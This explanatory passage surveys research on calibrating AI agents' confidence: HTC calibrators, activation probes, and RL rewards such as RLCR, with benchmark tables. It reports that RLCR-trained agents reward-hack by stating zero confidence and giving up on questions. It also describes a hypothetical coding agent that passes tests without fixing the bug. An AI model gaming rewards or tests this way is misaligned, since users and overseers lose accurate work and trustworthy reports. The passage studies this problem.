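A developer can leave an agent's model unchanged and train a separate calibrator on records of past runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents one such method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). HTC reduces a run's token probabilities to 48 numbers that describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how the run begins and ends, and how long it is. A simple classifier then uses these numbers to estimate the run's chance of success.

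On SimpleQA, HTC lowered the ECE from 0.121 for the agent's stated confidence to 0.068 and raised the AUROC from 0.655 to 0.752. On GPQA, the ECE fell from 0.454 to 0.102 and the AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. On that benchmark, HTC mostly corrected the general level of confidence and added little information about which runs had failed. The comparisons don't include a score based only on the number of steps, although such a score had beaten token probabilities on customer-service tasks.

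Zhang and colleagues report that a calibrator trained on several datasets had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared on GAIA, a dataset not used in its training. ECE measures calibration, so this result does not show how well the scores rank successful runs above failed ones.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested whether activations are more informative than token probabilities for agents too. Three open coding models, with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, worked on command-line, database and Python tasks for up to ten turns. One method averages the activations at the end of each action and fits a probe to the average. Another measures how far the activations move from one part of the run to the next. These are the average AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and task:

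| Method | Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated logprob | Token probabilities, combined into one number | 0.55 |
| HTC | Token probabilities over the whole run | 0.70 |
| Movement of activations | Changes between parts of the run | 0.70 |
| Probe on actions | Average activations at the end of actions | 0.76 |

The probe on actions beat HTC in eight of the nine combinations. It needs an open model and labelled runs, but no extra runs or prompts. Mammen and colleagues fitted and tested each probe on the same kind of task, so the results don't show whether it transfers to other kinds. They also ran each model once per task, so the probe may mostly recognise which tasks are hard, as in Xi and colleagues' experiment.

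### Training agents to report their confidence

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained the agent itself. They first measured how tools affect overconfidence, using only questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong both with and without tools. On HotpotQA, average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 86% without tools to 97% for an agent trained to search. On AIME 2024, a difficult school maths competition, it fell from 97% without tools to 87% for an agent trained to run Python code.

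Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, while faulty code often produces an error message. The agents used search only for factual questions and code only for maths, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject.

They then trained three search agents with RLCR's reward and with a modified one. The training questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set based on real Google searches. These are the results on SimpleQA, which the agents had not trained on:

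| Model and reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, right answers only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RLCR | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, modified | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right answers only | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 24.4% | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, modified | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B, right answers only | 42.2% | 0.287 | 0.874 |
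| Qwen3-4B, RLCR | 33.1% | 0.036 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-4B, modified | 41.8% | 0.106 | 0.929 |

Someone who looked only at ECE and AUROC would choose the RLCR agents, although they answered far fewer questions correctly. Xuan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning the agents found a way to earn reward without doing the task well. An agent that gives a wrong answer with zero stated confidence is perfectly calibrated on that question, and such answers are easy to rank below the others.

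This can happen even though an honest attempt is always the best policy, because the expected reward, 2pq − q², is zero whenever q is zero. An agent that always states zero therefore gains nothing by being right more often. On a hard question with a 20% chance of success, an agent that states 90% expects a reward of −0.45. Stating zero raises this to 0, and honestly stating 20% adds only another 0.04. Training can therefore achieve most of the possible improvement in reward by teaching the agent to give up. Damani and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-7B without a search tool, so the risk depends on the set-up.

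The modified reward always pays at least 1 for a right answer and never more than 0 for a wrong one:

right: 1 + β₁ · [1 − (1 − q)²]
wrong: −β₂ · q²

If the two weights are equal, the expected reward is p + β(2pq − q²). The agent still does best by stating its true probability of success, and the extra p rewards accuracy even when q is zero. This is equivalent to RLCR with less weight on the confidence term. If the weights are unequal, the best report is no longer the true probability. For example, if β₂ is twice β₁, an agent with an even chance of success does best by stating one third.

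The modified reward preserved accuracy, but the agents remained overconfident, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.33 even on the two sets they trained on. The improvement held when the agents switched from a stored copy of Wikipedia to a live search service. When Xuan and colleagues used the same reward to train an agent that runs Python, its ECE fell on all three maths sets but was still above 0.5 on the two hardest. All these agents had at most 7 billion parameters and gave short answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an agent that edits software or books flights.

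A reward for calibration also depends on the check that decides whether a run succeeded. Suppose a coding agent has learned to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Training rewards it for stating high confidence, because its patch will pass. Its stated confidence can be a perfectly calibrated estimate of the chance of passing the tests and still mislead a customer who wants to know whether the bug is gone.
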